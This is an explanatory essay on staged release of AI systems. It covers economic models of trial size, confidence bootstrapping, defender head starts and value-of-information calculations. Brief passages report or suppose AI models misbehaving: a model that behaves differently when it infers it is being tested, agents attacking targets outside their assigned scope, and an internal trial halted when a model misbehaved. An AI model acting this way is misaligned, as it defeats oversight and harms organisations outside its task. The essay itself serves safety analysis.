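Developers, rather than a single planner, decide when to release AI systems, and they bear only part of the damage. In the reversible example, a developer that receives the whole benefit but pays for half of the damage would release the system at any probability of harm up to 66%, while the limit for society is 39%. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem in their example when firms bear only the square root of the social damage, so that a sector doing damage of 4 pays for 2. With the new technology improving by 2.6% a year, every sector would have switched after about 31 years instead of 43.

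Governments may have the opposite incentive. Gans points out that one country can learn from another's experience, which tends to produce too little learning. If a country waits while another makes a full release, it avoids the first-period loss and still finds out whether the system is harmful. At a 30% probability of harm, this outcome is worth 0.63 to the country that waits and 0.43 to the one that goes first. Each would prefer the other to go first, and if both wait, neither learns anything from use. A developer that goes first in the hope of profit may then benefit everyone else, but its users still suffer any harm.

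The parties may also disagree about how likely the harm is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds its model around developers whose beliefs the regulator cannot observe.

### Learning in both ways at once

A developer can test a system while some people use it, but Gans treats learning from testing and learning from use separately. Suppose the release is irreversible, the probability of harm is 20%, and the available test catches half of all harmful systems. Testing alone is worth 0.45, and the best partial release alone is worth 0.43. If the test and the release have independent chances of revealing harm, releasing to about 37% of users during the test is worth 0.49. If the test catches 80% of harmful systems, however, the planner should still finish testing before releasing anything.

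Gans's model assumes that the chance of an alarm equals the share of users, so a release to 1% of users reveals only 1% of harmful systems. Questioning that assumption brings the larger gain, because in practice such a release may reveal a common harm almost as reliably as a full release. In the previous section's example, a release one hundredth of full size still produced enough reports after about 20 days.

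If a 1% release had a 95% chance of exposing a harmful system, it would be worth about 0.59 in the reversible example with a 30% probability of harm, and about 0.69 in the irreversible example with a 20% probability. In both examples, this is better than releasing to everyone or waiting for a test that catches 80% of harmful systems. Acemoglu and Lensman would have little reason to object, since they claim only that people can learn without *widespread* adoption. Gans recommends something similar outside his model, in a newspaper commentary called *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), where he calls for more small-scale experiments to identify harms while the damage can still be limited.

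A small release doesn't reveal harms that appear only when many people use a system. Gans's assumption may even be too optimistic for those harms, because half the users could reveal much less than half of what full adoption would.

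## Choosing the size and order of release stages

In Gans's model, a trial's informativeness equals the share of users it reaches. Guerreiro and colleagues drop this assumption in a May 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, and work out how large a trial should be when even a small one can provide a lot of information.

### The best size for a trial

A planner can release a system to everyone at once or try it on µ people first. The trial produces information about the harm with probability

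(µ / κ)^α, or 1 if µ is at least κ

where κ is the smallest trial that is certain to be informative. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the more the first few users teach. If κ is 100,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 1,000 users has a 10% chance of producing information. Under a proportional rule it would have a 1% chance.

The planner needs a trial only if she expects the system to do more harm than good, because otherwise she would release it to everyone. If the trial is informative and the system now looks worthwhile, she releases it. If she learns nothing, she withdraws it. The model compares the possible gain later with the harm now in a benefit–cost ratio:

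Λ = expected later gain per person from an informative trial / expected net harm per trial user

Both parts include a weight for how much the planner cares about each period. In a population of *N* people, the best trial size is

µ = κ × (αΛ*N* / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

or κ if the formula gives more, since additional users would teach her nothing.

Suppose a million people could use the system, κ is 100,000 and α is 0.5. If Λ is 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. Squaring this and multiplying by κ gives a best trial size of 25,000 users. If Λ is 0.04, the best size is 4,000 users.

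The table shows why the planner stops at 25,000 when Λ is 0.1. Its values are in units of the later gain per person, so each trial user counts as a loss of 10 units.

| Trial users | Chance of information | Expected later gain | Expected harm during the trial | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 20% | 200,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

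A trial large enough to guarantee an answer would be worth no more than having no trial at all.

The formula also implies that harms that are harder to detect call for smaller trials. If κ were 200,000, the best trial would have 12,500 users, because each user would provide less information but add just as much risk. The chance of learning anything would fall from 50% to 25%. Better detection lowers κ, which makes trials more informative and justifies larger ones.

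In this model, some trial is always worth running, however worried the planner is, because releasing the system to the first few users yields so much information relative to the harm it risks. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if trials had fixed costs, some systems would get neither a trial nor a release. They also assume that everyone can tell whether a trial was informative, but this is often unclear after a month without reports.

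They treat irreversible releases too simply. They represent irreversibility by removing the second period, so a trial has no value and the planner can only release the system or forbid it. But if she gave 4,000 people copies that she could not take back, she could still use what she learned to protect the other 996,000, as Gans's model allows.

### Why developers prefer larger trials

In the model, a developer left to itself would choose a larger trial than the planner. One reason is that the developer ignores most of the harm to other people. It suffers at most as much from the system as a single household does, while the planner counts the harm to all households. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, so a developer expects less harm during the trial and a better chance of releasing the system afterwards.

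If the developer's ratio were 0.1 and society's 0.04, the developer would want 25,000 trial users and society would want 4,000. The developer's ratio is 2.5 times society's, but its trial would be more than six times as large because the best size grows with the square of the ratio when α is 0.5. A developer that suffered none of the harm would skip the trial and release to everyone who would pay.

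Customers can restrain the developer by paying less for a product that they expect to hurt them. This restraint fails when they don't foresee the harm. People who enjoy a flattering chatbot may pay full price even if it is bad for them, which widens the gap between the developer's choice and the one society would make.

### Taxes and required trials

Economists often recommend taxing a company for the harm it does to others. If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, a tax equal to the actual damage would lead the developer to choose the right trial and the right release. But suppose they disagree about a release that would earn the developer $50 million. The regulator expects it to cause $100 million of damage, and the developer expects $20 million. The developer therefore expects to pay $20 million in tax, so it releases the system.

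The regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects. A charge of $100 million would prevent this release. Using a charge to get the right trial size is harder, because an optimistic developer also overestimates how much it will gain from the trial's result. The charge has to correct for that too, so the regulator needs to know what the developer believes. More optimistic developers would owe more, which gives every developer a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. If the regulator charges all developers the same rate, some will still run trials that are too large and others will run trials that are too small.

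Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator limit the number of users directly. In the example, it would allow a trial with up to 4,000 people. Every developer in the model wants at least that many, so each would use the full allowance, whatever it privately believed. After the trial, the regulator would either approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. This also works when a developer could not afford to pay for a disaster, whereas a tax on actual damage is much less effective in that case.

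The proposal has precedents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted these "sandboxes". The EU's AI Act also provides for them, while the United States relies more on holding companies liable after harm occurs.

A limit on users solves the problem of hidden beliefs, but the regulator still has to estimate the harm, κ and α. The preprint doesn't study what happens if those estimates are wrong. It also evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs, so its results can't show that a cautious regulator is right and an optimistic developer is wrong.

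### Letting each safe stage justify the next

The model contains one trial and one decision, but developers usually widen a release in several steps. Strigini (2025) gives an example that shows why the first step should be small. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner designs have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a newly certified design then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that such assessments are occasionally very wrong.

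Experience reduces this doubt quickly. By the same arithmetic, 500 flights without an accident would lower the risk of an accident on the next flight to about 1 in 135,000. But a bad design would almost certainly crash within 500 flights, so making those flights carries a 10% chance of an accident.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, developed a rule for how far each safe stage justifies the next. They call the process confidence bootstrapping. The assessor starts with a confidence *P* that the system has no dangerous fault. She has no view on how bad a fault would be, so she makes the least favourable assumption, as in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived all the operation so far. Her confidence that the system will survive *k* times as much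 again is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k* + 1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

using whichever value of *x* makes this lowest.

A very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a slightly faulty one would probably survive the next stage, so the worst case is a system between these two. If *P* is 80% and the next stage is three times as long as all the operation so far, the worst-case system has about a 60% chance of surviving this far and a 13% chance of surviving through the end of the next stage. The assessor can then be about 90% confident that the next stage will pass without a mishap.

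The table shows how much prior confidence she needs for stages of different sizes:

| Next stage, compared with all operation so far | To be 90% confident of no mishap | To be 95% confident | To be 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor needs only modest confidence that the system is sound to justify a small next stage. If the next stage is 100 times as large as everything before it, she needs almost as much confidence at the start as she wants to have at the end, because the clean record adds very little.

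Bishop and colleagues give an example with self-driving cars in which *P* is about 80% and the developer accepts a 10% chance of a mishap at each stage. The developer runs one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After those 13 car-months without a mishap, it can allow 39 more, or another 4.3 months with nine cars.

The 10% applies to each stage separately, so the risk over the whole programme could approach 20%, the chance that the car has a serious fault. The first month also needs its own justification because there is no record yet. In the worst case, a faulty car fails immediately, and the risk in that month alone is 20%.

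The same rule would let a chatbot's developer expand use quickly. If the developer began with 10,000 clean uses and made each stage three times as large as all previous use, total use would quadruple with each stage and pass 100 million after seven more stages. This assumes that nothing went wrong and that someone would have noticed any failure.

### When a release grows faster than its record

A developer also needs to know how long its confidence will last in calendar time. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that the record supports. A growing fleet reaches this horizon sooner. If the horizon is *k* times the past operation and a manufacturer adds cars at a constant rate, the horizon in calendar time is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the period since production began. With a *k* of 5, a first year without failures supports about 1.45 more years,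 compared with five for a fleet of constant size.

In one example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. If the fleet stayed at five, the developer could be 95% confident of no mishaps for the next ten years. Adding ten vehicles a month would shorten this period to about ten months. If the developer instead added three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period would never fall below 15.4 months, leaving more time to investigate a problem before it ended.

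Software can spread much faster than cars. If use of a chatbot doubled every month and *k* were 3, the horizon would stay at about two months while that growth continued. The developer's clean record would keep growing without giving it more time to react. To lengthen the horizon, the developer would have to slow the growth in use or find other evidence of safety.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), an earlier version of the work, explains two limits that matter a great deal for AI: the system and its use must stay the same from one stage to the next, and a single mishap destroys the confidence. AI developers often admit a different kind of user at the next stage or fix a fault found in the last one, which means much of the old record may no longer apply.

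Salako and Muhammad show how an assessor can pick out the part of a record that still applies, using the log of a car's safety monitor as an example. Each entry identifies the software version and the driving conditions, and the assessor counts only the entries from the conditions of interest. A chatbot's developer could similarly separate medical sessions from programming sessions, instead of treating a million problem-free programming sessions as evidence about medical advice.

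### Conditions for release under uncertainty

Confidence bootstrapping requires some initial confidence from another source. A self-driving car developer can remove much of its uncertainty about safety only by deploying the car, but it can't justify deployment while the uncertainty is so high. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose permitting a release when the expected level of safety is acceptable, even if the true level might be worse, as long as the developer meets four conditions.

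A developer must test a self-driving car as thoroughly as is practicable before releasing it. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with ten billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and ten million miles of road tests. Even this much testing misses many rare events. If there are 50 kinds of hazard, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles, the recorded driving would probably contain about 32 of them. One of the other 18 would occur about every 5.5 million miles.

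The second condition is rigorous engineering. Good practice for machine learning is still developing, but some practices are known to be bad, such as training a system on the data meant for checking its safety. A developer also can't neglect established methods in the rest of the car because machine learning is immature.

The developer must also monitor the cars in use and respond to every incident, including near misses. Waiting for several fatal crashes before acting would be unacceptable. If near misses are much more common than crashes, the developer can use them to find problems sooner and with much less harm. In Strigini's example, a warning light or a difficult landing could reveal a bad design before anyone was killed.

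Finally, the developer needs a strong safety culture, because the other conditions depend on its willingness to act on bad news. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that the first release can meet a low standard because updates will fix its faults. They would allow a developer to learn after release only if it already had good reason to expect that the product was safe enough. Their position is stricter than that of Sam Altman, whom Guerreiro and colleagues quote as saying in 2025 that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

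A developer needs both these conditions, which help it judge whether it deserves its initial confidence, and the calculations of Bishop and colleagues, which help it choose how large a stage should be. The condition about culture is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a company may sincerely promise to respond to every incident and then hesitate when a response would delay a profitable product.

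### Stages that give defenders a head start

Some stages are meant to prepare the world for a model's wider release, whether or not the developer learns anything new about the model. For example, a developer that already knows a model is good at finding security flaws may give it first to people who can repair those flaws.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) studies a game in which a laboratory decides how long defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and distribute a repair, and then wait for users to install it. Each round lasts a week, and users take about nine weeks to install a repair everywhere.

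By the paper's estimates, an attacker using Claude Mythos Preview has a 31% chance each week of finding a given flaw, then a 26% chance each week of writing a working exploit. Both steps together take about seven weeks on average, while a defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to distribute a repair. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the repair usually comes first.

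Giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender much. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's losses barely change. Withholding the new model from everyone doesn't give the defender a head start either, because both sides keep using the old one.

Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to repair. This reduces the attack frequency by about a fifth compared with releasing to everyone at once. When they varied their estimates of what the models can do, some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of the simulations for each of four model upgrades.

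The conclusion that a head start helps is much better supported than the figure of 168 days. The best head start is 12 weeks if there is only one flaw, and it gets shorter as delay becomes more expensive for the laboratory, a cost that Landolt and colleagues had to assume. They also didn't measure the models' weekly chances of success, but had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from published test results.

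Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers can't obtain an equally good model during the head start. A rival's release or a leak like Stable Diffusion's would end the advantage. They leave competition between laboratories and differences between defenders to later work. The differences between defenders matter because a large software company may repair its products within weeks, while a small hospital may not know which software it runs.

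A developer can use an early release stage to learn how a system will behave in general use, or to give defenders a head start over attackers. For learning, it wants a small group that resembles its future users. For a head start, it wants as many capable defenders as it can admit without letting in attackers. A learning stage should end when the evidence is strong enough to decide what to do next, which may be to withdraw the system. A head start should end when the defenders have had time to make their repairs, and it makes sense only if the developer expects attackers to get similar abilities eventually.

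### Four staged releases

The table compares four releases by purpose, participants and result.

| Release | Who had access first | What the stage was for | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The public, but only to smaller versions | Time for OpenAI and research partners to study misuse | OpenAI published the full model after nine months |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, reported July 2026 | A limited number of OpenAI's staff | Learning how the model behaved during long tasks | New tests, more training and monitoring of whole sessions |
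| Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Selected partners in Project Glasswing | Finding and repairing security flaws, and perhaps learning about the model | Partners repaired their software |
| GPT-6 Astra, from August 2026 | OpenAI's staff under stricter controls, and outside testers | Checking dangerous abilities and putting safeguards in place | A delay of some weeks and a restricted public version |

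OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it worried that people would use them to produce deceptive writing. It released the largest version in November 2019, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This finding was weak evidence about the largest version, because only a small group had had access to it. Releasing the model in stages gave researchers more time to study it, but OpenAI published the weights, so it could not have withdrawn a version if they had found something alarming.

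The internal trial of the long-horizon model comes closest to a stage designed for learning. OpenAI could stop the trial at once, and did so when the model misbehaved. The corrected model then started again with a small stage, as it should have under the reasoning of Bishop and colleagues. The trial's main weakness was that OpenAI's employees may give a model quite different work than the public would.

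Economists and computer scientists interpret Project Glasswing differently. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a trial to generate information about risks before a wider release, and take it as evidence that companies will restrict a release to learn. Landolt and colleagues see it as a head start on repairing flaws. The results they report fit the second interpretation better. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

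Mozilla's experience showed what the model could do, but it was poor evidence about misuse. A trusted security team would be very unlikely to attack anyone whether the model was safe or dangerous, so the likelihood ratio of the team's good behaviour is close to 1. Repairs made with the preview may be one more reason why Anthropic later found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, but a count of detected misuse can't show how much the repairs contributed.

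In releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first tightened the controls on its own staff's work, then released a restricted version to the public and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. This order makes sense because the public could benefit from most of the model while OpenAI kept control of its most dangerous part.

Outsiders had little chance to influence the decision because AISI published its test of Astra's attacks outside the permitted scope only on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. OpenAI presumably knew some of the results earlier, but people deciding whether to use the model in those weeks did not know them.

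OpenAI has since shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it will stop between versions. Experience with GPT-6 Astra helps show which problems to look for in later versions such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it can't count as a clean first stage for them.

The order of stages matters most when one of them can't be undone. In their survey of experts, Uuk and colleagues describe staged release as requiring hosted access before a developer publishes a model's weights. If OpenAI had followed this order with GPT-2, it could have watched how people used each version while it could still withdraw that version.

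A developer that wants both to learn about a model and to give defenders a head start should usually study the model's own behaviour first, because a defender whose agent attacks targets outside its assignment may harm the organisations the defender was supposed to protect. But if a rival is about to release a similar model, a long internal study could use up the time defenders need. The developer may then have to let defenders start under close supervision before the study is finished.

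### When a stage teaches little

The experts in the survey did not put staged release among their eight priority measures, which included outside audits before release and incident reporting. They may still have considered it useful, since the priority list depended partly on which measures they chose most often for a combination of ten, and at least 91% thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. But there are good reasons to doubt that a stage will provide much information by itself.

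People who intend to misuse a system may wait for a wider release. A trial that admits only vetted companies keeps most of them out. This protects the public, but it gives the trial almost no exposure to deliberate misuse, however long it runs. An open trial isn't much better if skilled attackers avoid revealing their methods while the developer is watching closely and can easily block them. The developer should therefore not treat a first stage with little misuse as evidence that criminals aren't interested. Testers can imitate attackers before the wider release, as AISI does, and the developer can keep monitoring afterwards.

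A small group may also differ from the people who will use the system later. Suppose that a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100 teenage users, and that teenagers make up only 1% of an early trial but will make up 10% of users after public release. A trial with 4,000 people would include about 40 teenagers and have a 33% chance of at least one case of serious harm among them. If the trial had the same share of teenagers as the public release, it would include 400, and the chance would be 98%. The formula of Guerreiro and colleagues depends only on the number of participants, so by that formula the two trials are equally good.

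Choosing participants at random from future users solves much of this problem. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o came close to doing this, but it measured the wrong thing. A developer can also recruit extra participants from groups that are especially at risk, then adjust the results to match the public.

A developer also learns little from a stage if nobody has decided what result would stop the release. Suppose a dangerous system would produce an average of ten reports of harm during a trial, and an acceptable one would produce an average of one. The developer decides beforehand to stop the release if it receives four or more reports. A dangerous system would pass about 1% of the time, and an acceptable one would pass 98% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that the system was dangerous should be about 1% confident after learning that it passed.

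Without such a rule, a developer that receives six reports may persuade itself that most of them are mistaken. If the developer would widen the release 90% of the time with a dangerous system and 99% of the time with an acceptable one, the same person should still be about 48% confident that the system is dangerous after seeing the release widened. The users in both trials had the same experiences and ran the same risks. OpenAI was in a similar position before the GPT-4o update, because it had no rule for how much weight to give its expert testers' unease.

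A limit on the number of reports can lead to the wrong decision, because the reports may all concern a minor fault, or a single report may describe something so serious that the developer should stop immediately. The developer can therefore set different limits for harms of different severity and explain any exception it makes. If it publishes the limits before the stage begins, outsiders can at least see when it has departed from them.

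## Estimating what a further test or trial is worth

A developer that has decided in advance which results would stop a release can also estimate whether getting those results is worth the time and money. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before.

Suppose a system has a 30% probability of being harmful. Releasing it brings a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 3 if it is harmful, and withholding it brings nothing. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a planner who can get no further evidence should withhold it.

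### Perfect information and real tests

If the planner could find out for certain whether the system is harmful, she would release it only if it were safe. She would then gain 1 in 70% of cases and lose nothing in the others, which is worth 0.70. The expected value of perfect information is

average value if she always chooses correctly − value of her best choice now

or 0.70 − 0 in this case. No test can be worth more than that, so she can reject any test that costs more than 0.70 without asking how accurate it is.

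The expected value of sample information is the equivalent for a real test, which makes mistakes. The planner works out her best decision after each possible result, averages the values of those decisions according to how likely each result is, and subtracts the value of her best choice now. Suppose an outside test catches 80% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. There is a 63% chance that the system is safe and passes, and a 6% chance that it is harmful and passes. If she releases it only after a pass, the test is worth

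0.63 × 1 − 0.06 × 3 = 0.45

A limited trial with real users might catch 60% of harmful systems and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. By the same calculation, the trial is worth about 0.31 before subtracting its costs.

### Evidence that cannot change the decision

A test has no value for a decision unless at least one possible result would change that decision. In the example, the planner should release the system only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Suppose a test caught 20% of harmful systems, with the same false alarm rate as before. A pass would lower the probability of harm only from 30% to about 28%, so she would withhold the system whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing to her.

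Kaur's release rule gives the general condition. For a planner who would otherwise withhold the system, a clean result changes the decision only if

likelihood ratio < 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds of harm)

where the loss ratio is the cost of releasing a harmful system divided by the cost of withholding a safe one. Here the loss ratio is 3 and the prior odds are 3 to 7, so the limit is about 0.78. A pass on the outside test has a likelihood ratio of 0.22, well below this limit. In Kaur's example of a rare harm, a clean run of 520 prompts had a ratio of 0.77. That would just change the planner's decision, but the 520 prompts would be worth only about 0.005 to her.

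A result can also come too late. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that developers should evaluate systems early enough to influence decisions, and that the results must reach the people who make them. AISI's late report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, could not help anyone who had to decide before it appeared.

### Different blind spots

The value of a second piece of evidence depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the planner releases the system only if it passes both the test and the trial. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful system has an 8% chance of passing both, and the two together are worth about 0.53. But if the trial misses every harmful system that the test misses, the trial adds nothing, because any alarm it raises about a system that passed the test is false and the planner should ignore it.

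| Evidence | Chance that she releases a harmful system | Chance that she releases a safe system | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test | 20% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Limited trial | 40% | 95% | 0.31 |
| Both, if the trial misses everything the test misses | 20% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Both, if their mistakes are independent | 8% | 86% | 0.53 |
| Both, if the trial catches everything the test misses | 0% | 86% | 0.60 |
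| Perfect information | 0% | 100% | 0.70 |

More testing of the same kind would help less. A larger version of the outside test might raise fewer false alarms, but it would still miss the harms it was not designed to find. Even with no false alarms, it would be worth 0.52, slightly less than the original test combined with a mediocre trial whose errors are independent of the test's.

A source that looks useless by itself can therefore be worth adding. A trial that catches only the 20% of harmful systems that the test misses would be worth nothing alone, because the planner would not release the system even after a clean result. Combined with the test, it adds 0.15. A trial that caught 80% of harmful systems would add nothing if the test already caught the same ones.

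*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that when people receive advice from an AI system, what usually matters is the joint value of the advice and what they already know. It also discusses the mistake of ignoring the correlation between two signals. In the example, a planner who wrongly believed that the test and trial made independent mistakes would put the probability of harm at about 4% after two clean results. If the trial had missed everything the test missed, the correct figure would be 9%.

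Evaluation awareness can give many different tests the same blind spot. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal. Ten outside teams could then write quite different tests and learn little more than one team would. Evidence from real use, or from tests the model cannot recognise, would be worth more to the planner than an eleventh such test.

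### Delay, harm during the trial and the number of people

The calculation so far has ignored the time it takes to gather evidence. Suppose the gain and the loss are spread evenly over the year in which people will use the system. A test that takes a month uses up a twelfth of that year, so its value falls from 0.45 to 0.41. If a two-month trial follows the test, only nine months remain, and their combined value falls from 0.53 to 0.39. The planner should then skip the trial and release the system after it passes the test. The trial would be worth waiting for only if it took less than about seven weeks.

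The harm during a trial is often small by comparison. If 1% of users take part for two months, the expected harm to them is 0.3 × 3 × 0.01 × 2/12, or about 0.0015. Running the test first reduces this further, because a pass lowers the probability of harm from 30% to about 9%. But this estimate assumes that harm grows with the number of users. If a harmful system could do all its damage during the trial, for example by publishing a working cyberattack, the expected loss from the trial would be 0.9, while the evidence gained would be worth 0.31.

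Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, derives a similar rule for companies considering an AI product. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost, so high uncertainty alone does not justify one. The rule counts only learning that the company can still use after it fully adopts the product. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, is concerned with learning how to use a product profitably and not with harm.

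The value of information grows with the number of people a decision affects, while the cost of a test may hardly change. *Estimated Monetary Value of Future Research Clarifying Uncertainties* calculates that knowing exactly how well hearing screening works would be worth $45 per American adult affected, or $2.4 billion over everyone affected in the next five years. If a gain of 1 in the AI example means $10 per user, the outside test is worth $4.50 per user, which is $45 million for a system with 10 million users and $45,000 for one with 10,000.

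The estimate should also include a test's value for later versions. If a developer can rerun a test with little effort on each of the next five versions, and it stays equally informative, building it is worth roughly six times as much as it would be for one release. A usage record from one version applies less well to later ones, so the planner should give a trial less credit for them.

### Published estimates for AI systems

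Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a further safety test or trial would be worth before a general-purpose AI model is released. The closest example comes from dentistry. Schwendicke, Cejudo Grano de Oro and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Caries Detection*, simulated what happens to teeth over a lifetime with and without dentists using AI to find decay on X-rays. The simulation accounts for missed decay and unnecessary treatment through their effects on costs and on how long people keep their teeth.

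On average, dentists with AI cost less (€378 against €419) and saved teeth for longer (62.8 years against 60.4). Perfect information about everything uncertain would be worth €12.40 if the payer cared only about cost. The researchers also estimated the value of learning one thing at a time:

| What the payer would learn | Value |
|---|---|
| Whether the patients have a high or low risk of decay | €6.61 |
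| How accurate the AI is, with more training data | €0.87 |
| Exactly how much the AI costs, between €4 and €12 per use | €0 |

The last row illustrates the rule about changing decisions. Within that range of prices, dentists with AI were cheaper on average, so knowing the exact price would not have changed the choice. Patients' risk mattered more because the AI saved money among high-risk patients but could cost more than it saved among low-risk ones.

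Other studies attach a value to information about AI without addressing the release of a particular system. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) estimates what better information about models' quality would be worth to someone choosing among them, and finds a gap of roughly $35,000 in one comparison. It concerns the quality of work rather than harm. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three skilled forecasters to find questions whose answers would significantly change their views on AI risk. Eight forecasters then estimated how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A question that is informative in this sense has no decision value if nobody would act differently after learning the answer.

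### Approval with research, or only in research

Health services make similar decisions about treatments that look promising but are not well tested. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out rules for choosing among four options: approve the treatment, reject it, approve it while research continues, or allow it "only in research", which means patients can get it only by taking part in a suitable study.

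The planner has the same options after her system passes the outside test. She can release it and stop studying it, hold a two-month trial first, or release it to everyone and watch for two months. Assume that watching everyone would reveal as much as the trial:

| Choice after the test | Value if she can withdraw the system | Value if she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Approve while research continues | 0.47 | 0.41 |
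| Only in research | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If she can withdraw the system, she should approve it and keep watching, as Gans's optimist would with a reversible release. If she can't, the choice depends on how bad the harm would be. With a loss of 5 instead of 3, approval would be worth 0.30 and the trial 0.36.

Claxton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about costs that a health service can't recover, such as specialised equipment for a treatment that later proves ineffective. These costs can justify restricting a treatment to use "only in research", even if the service expects it to be worthwhile and research could continue after approval. Waiting lets the service put off buying the equipment while keeping the option to approve the treatment later.

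Another reason to wait is that approval may make the research impossible. Patients have little reason to join a randomised trial if they can get the treatment anyway, and manufacturers have little reason to pay for one. The health service must weigh the benefit of early approval to today's patients against the benefit of better evidence to future patients. AI developers similarly lose their comparison group once everyone has access to what they want to test.

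Sometimes only widespread use can provide the evidence, for example about rare or long-term side effects. Claxton and colleagues then allow approval with research even for a treatment they expect to do more harm than good overall, after counting the health that the money could have bought elsewhere. The research must be impossible without approval and worth its cost, and its net benefit must exceed the expected loss from using the treatment in the meantime. Gans's pessimist, who releases a system to learn whether it is harmful, reasons in much the same way.

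They also ask whether some uncertainty will resolve without research. There is little point in a three-year study of a treatment if a better one will arrive in two years. This situation is common with AI models. For example, a six-month trial can't inform a decision about a model that the developer will replace in four months.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, has applied these categories to AI. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) allows hospitals to use four products for two years while the companies collect more evidence. NICE may withdraw the guidance if they don't. In one study, emergency doctors found 74% of fractures with one of these products and 61% without it. NICE considered the risk low because a health professional still makes the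 treatment decision and a specialist later reviews the X-ray. NICE restricted a fifth product to research because it found no study comparing health professionals' readings with and without the product.

NICE was stricter about software that looks for signs of lung cancer. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* (2023) recommended more research before any of the products guided medical decisions. NICE found no evidence for 10 of the 14 products it considered, and doubted that results from hospital patients would apply to people referred by family doctors, who are less likely to have cancer. Centres already using the software could continue only alongside a clinician's review and as part of an evaluation.

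The comparison with general-purpose AI fails in several ways. NICE advises a health service that can decline to pay for a product outside a study, but a chatbot's developer usually decides for itself when to release it. NICE noted that all the chest X-ray software in clinical use had fixed algorithms. A two-year study of such software can produce evidence about a product hospitals still use, whereas a general-purpose model may have had many successors by then.

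Health economists can also measure benefits and harms in the same unit, such as years of healthy life, and most of a treatment's harm falls on the patients who receive it. An AI system's benefits might include cheaper software, while its harms might include a break-in at a company that never used it. A planner who puts both into one calculation has to decide how large a saving would justify a break-in, and the victims may disagree.

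### Keeping a record of who found what

Most of the planner's numbers are guesses, especially the share of harmful systems that each source would catch. Developers and outside researchers could measure some of these numbers by checking, after each release, how well the earlier evidence worked.

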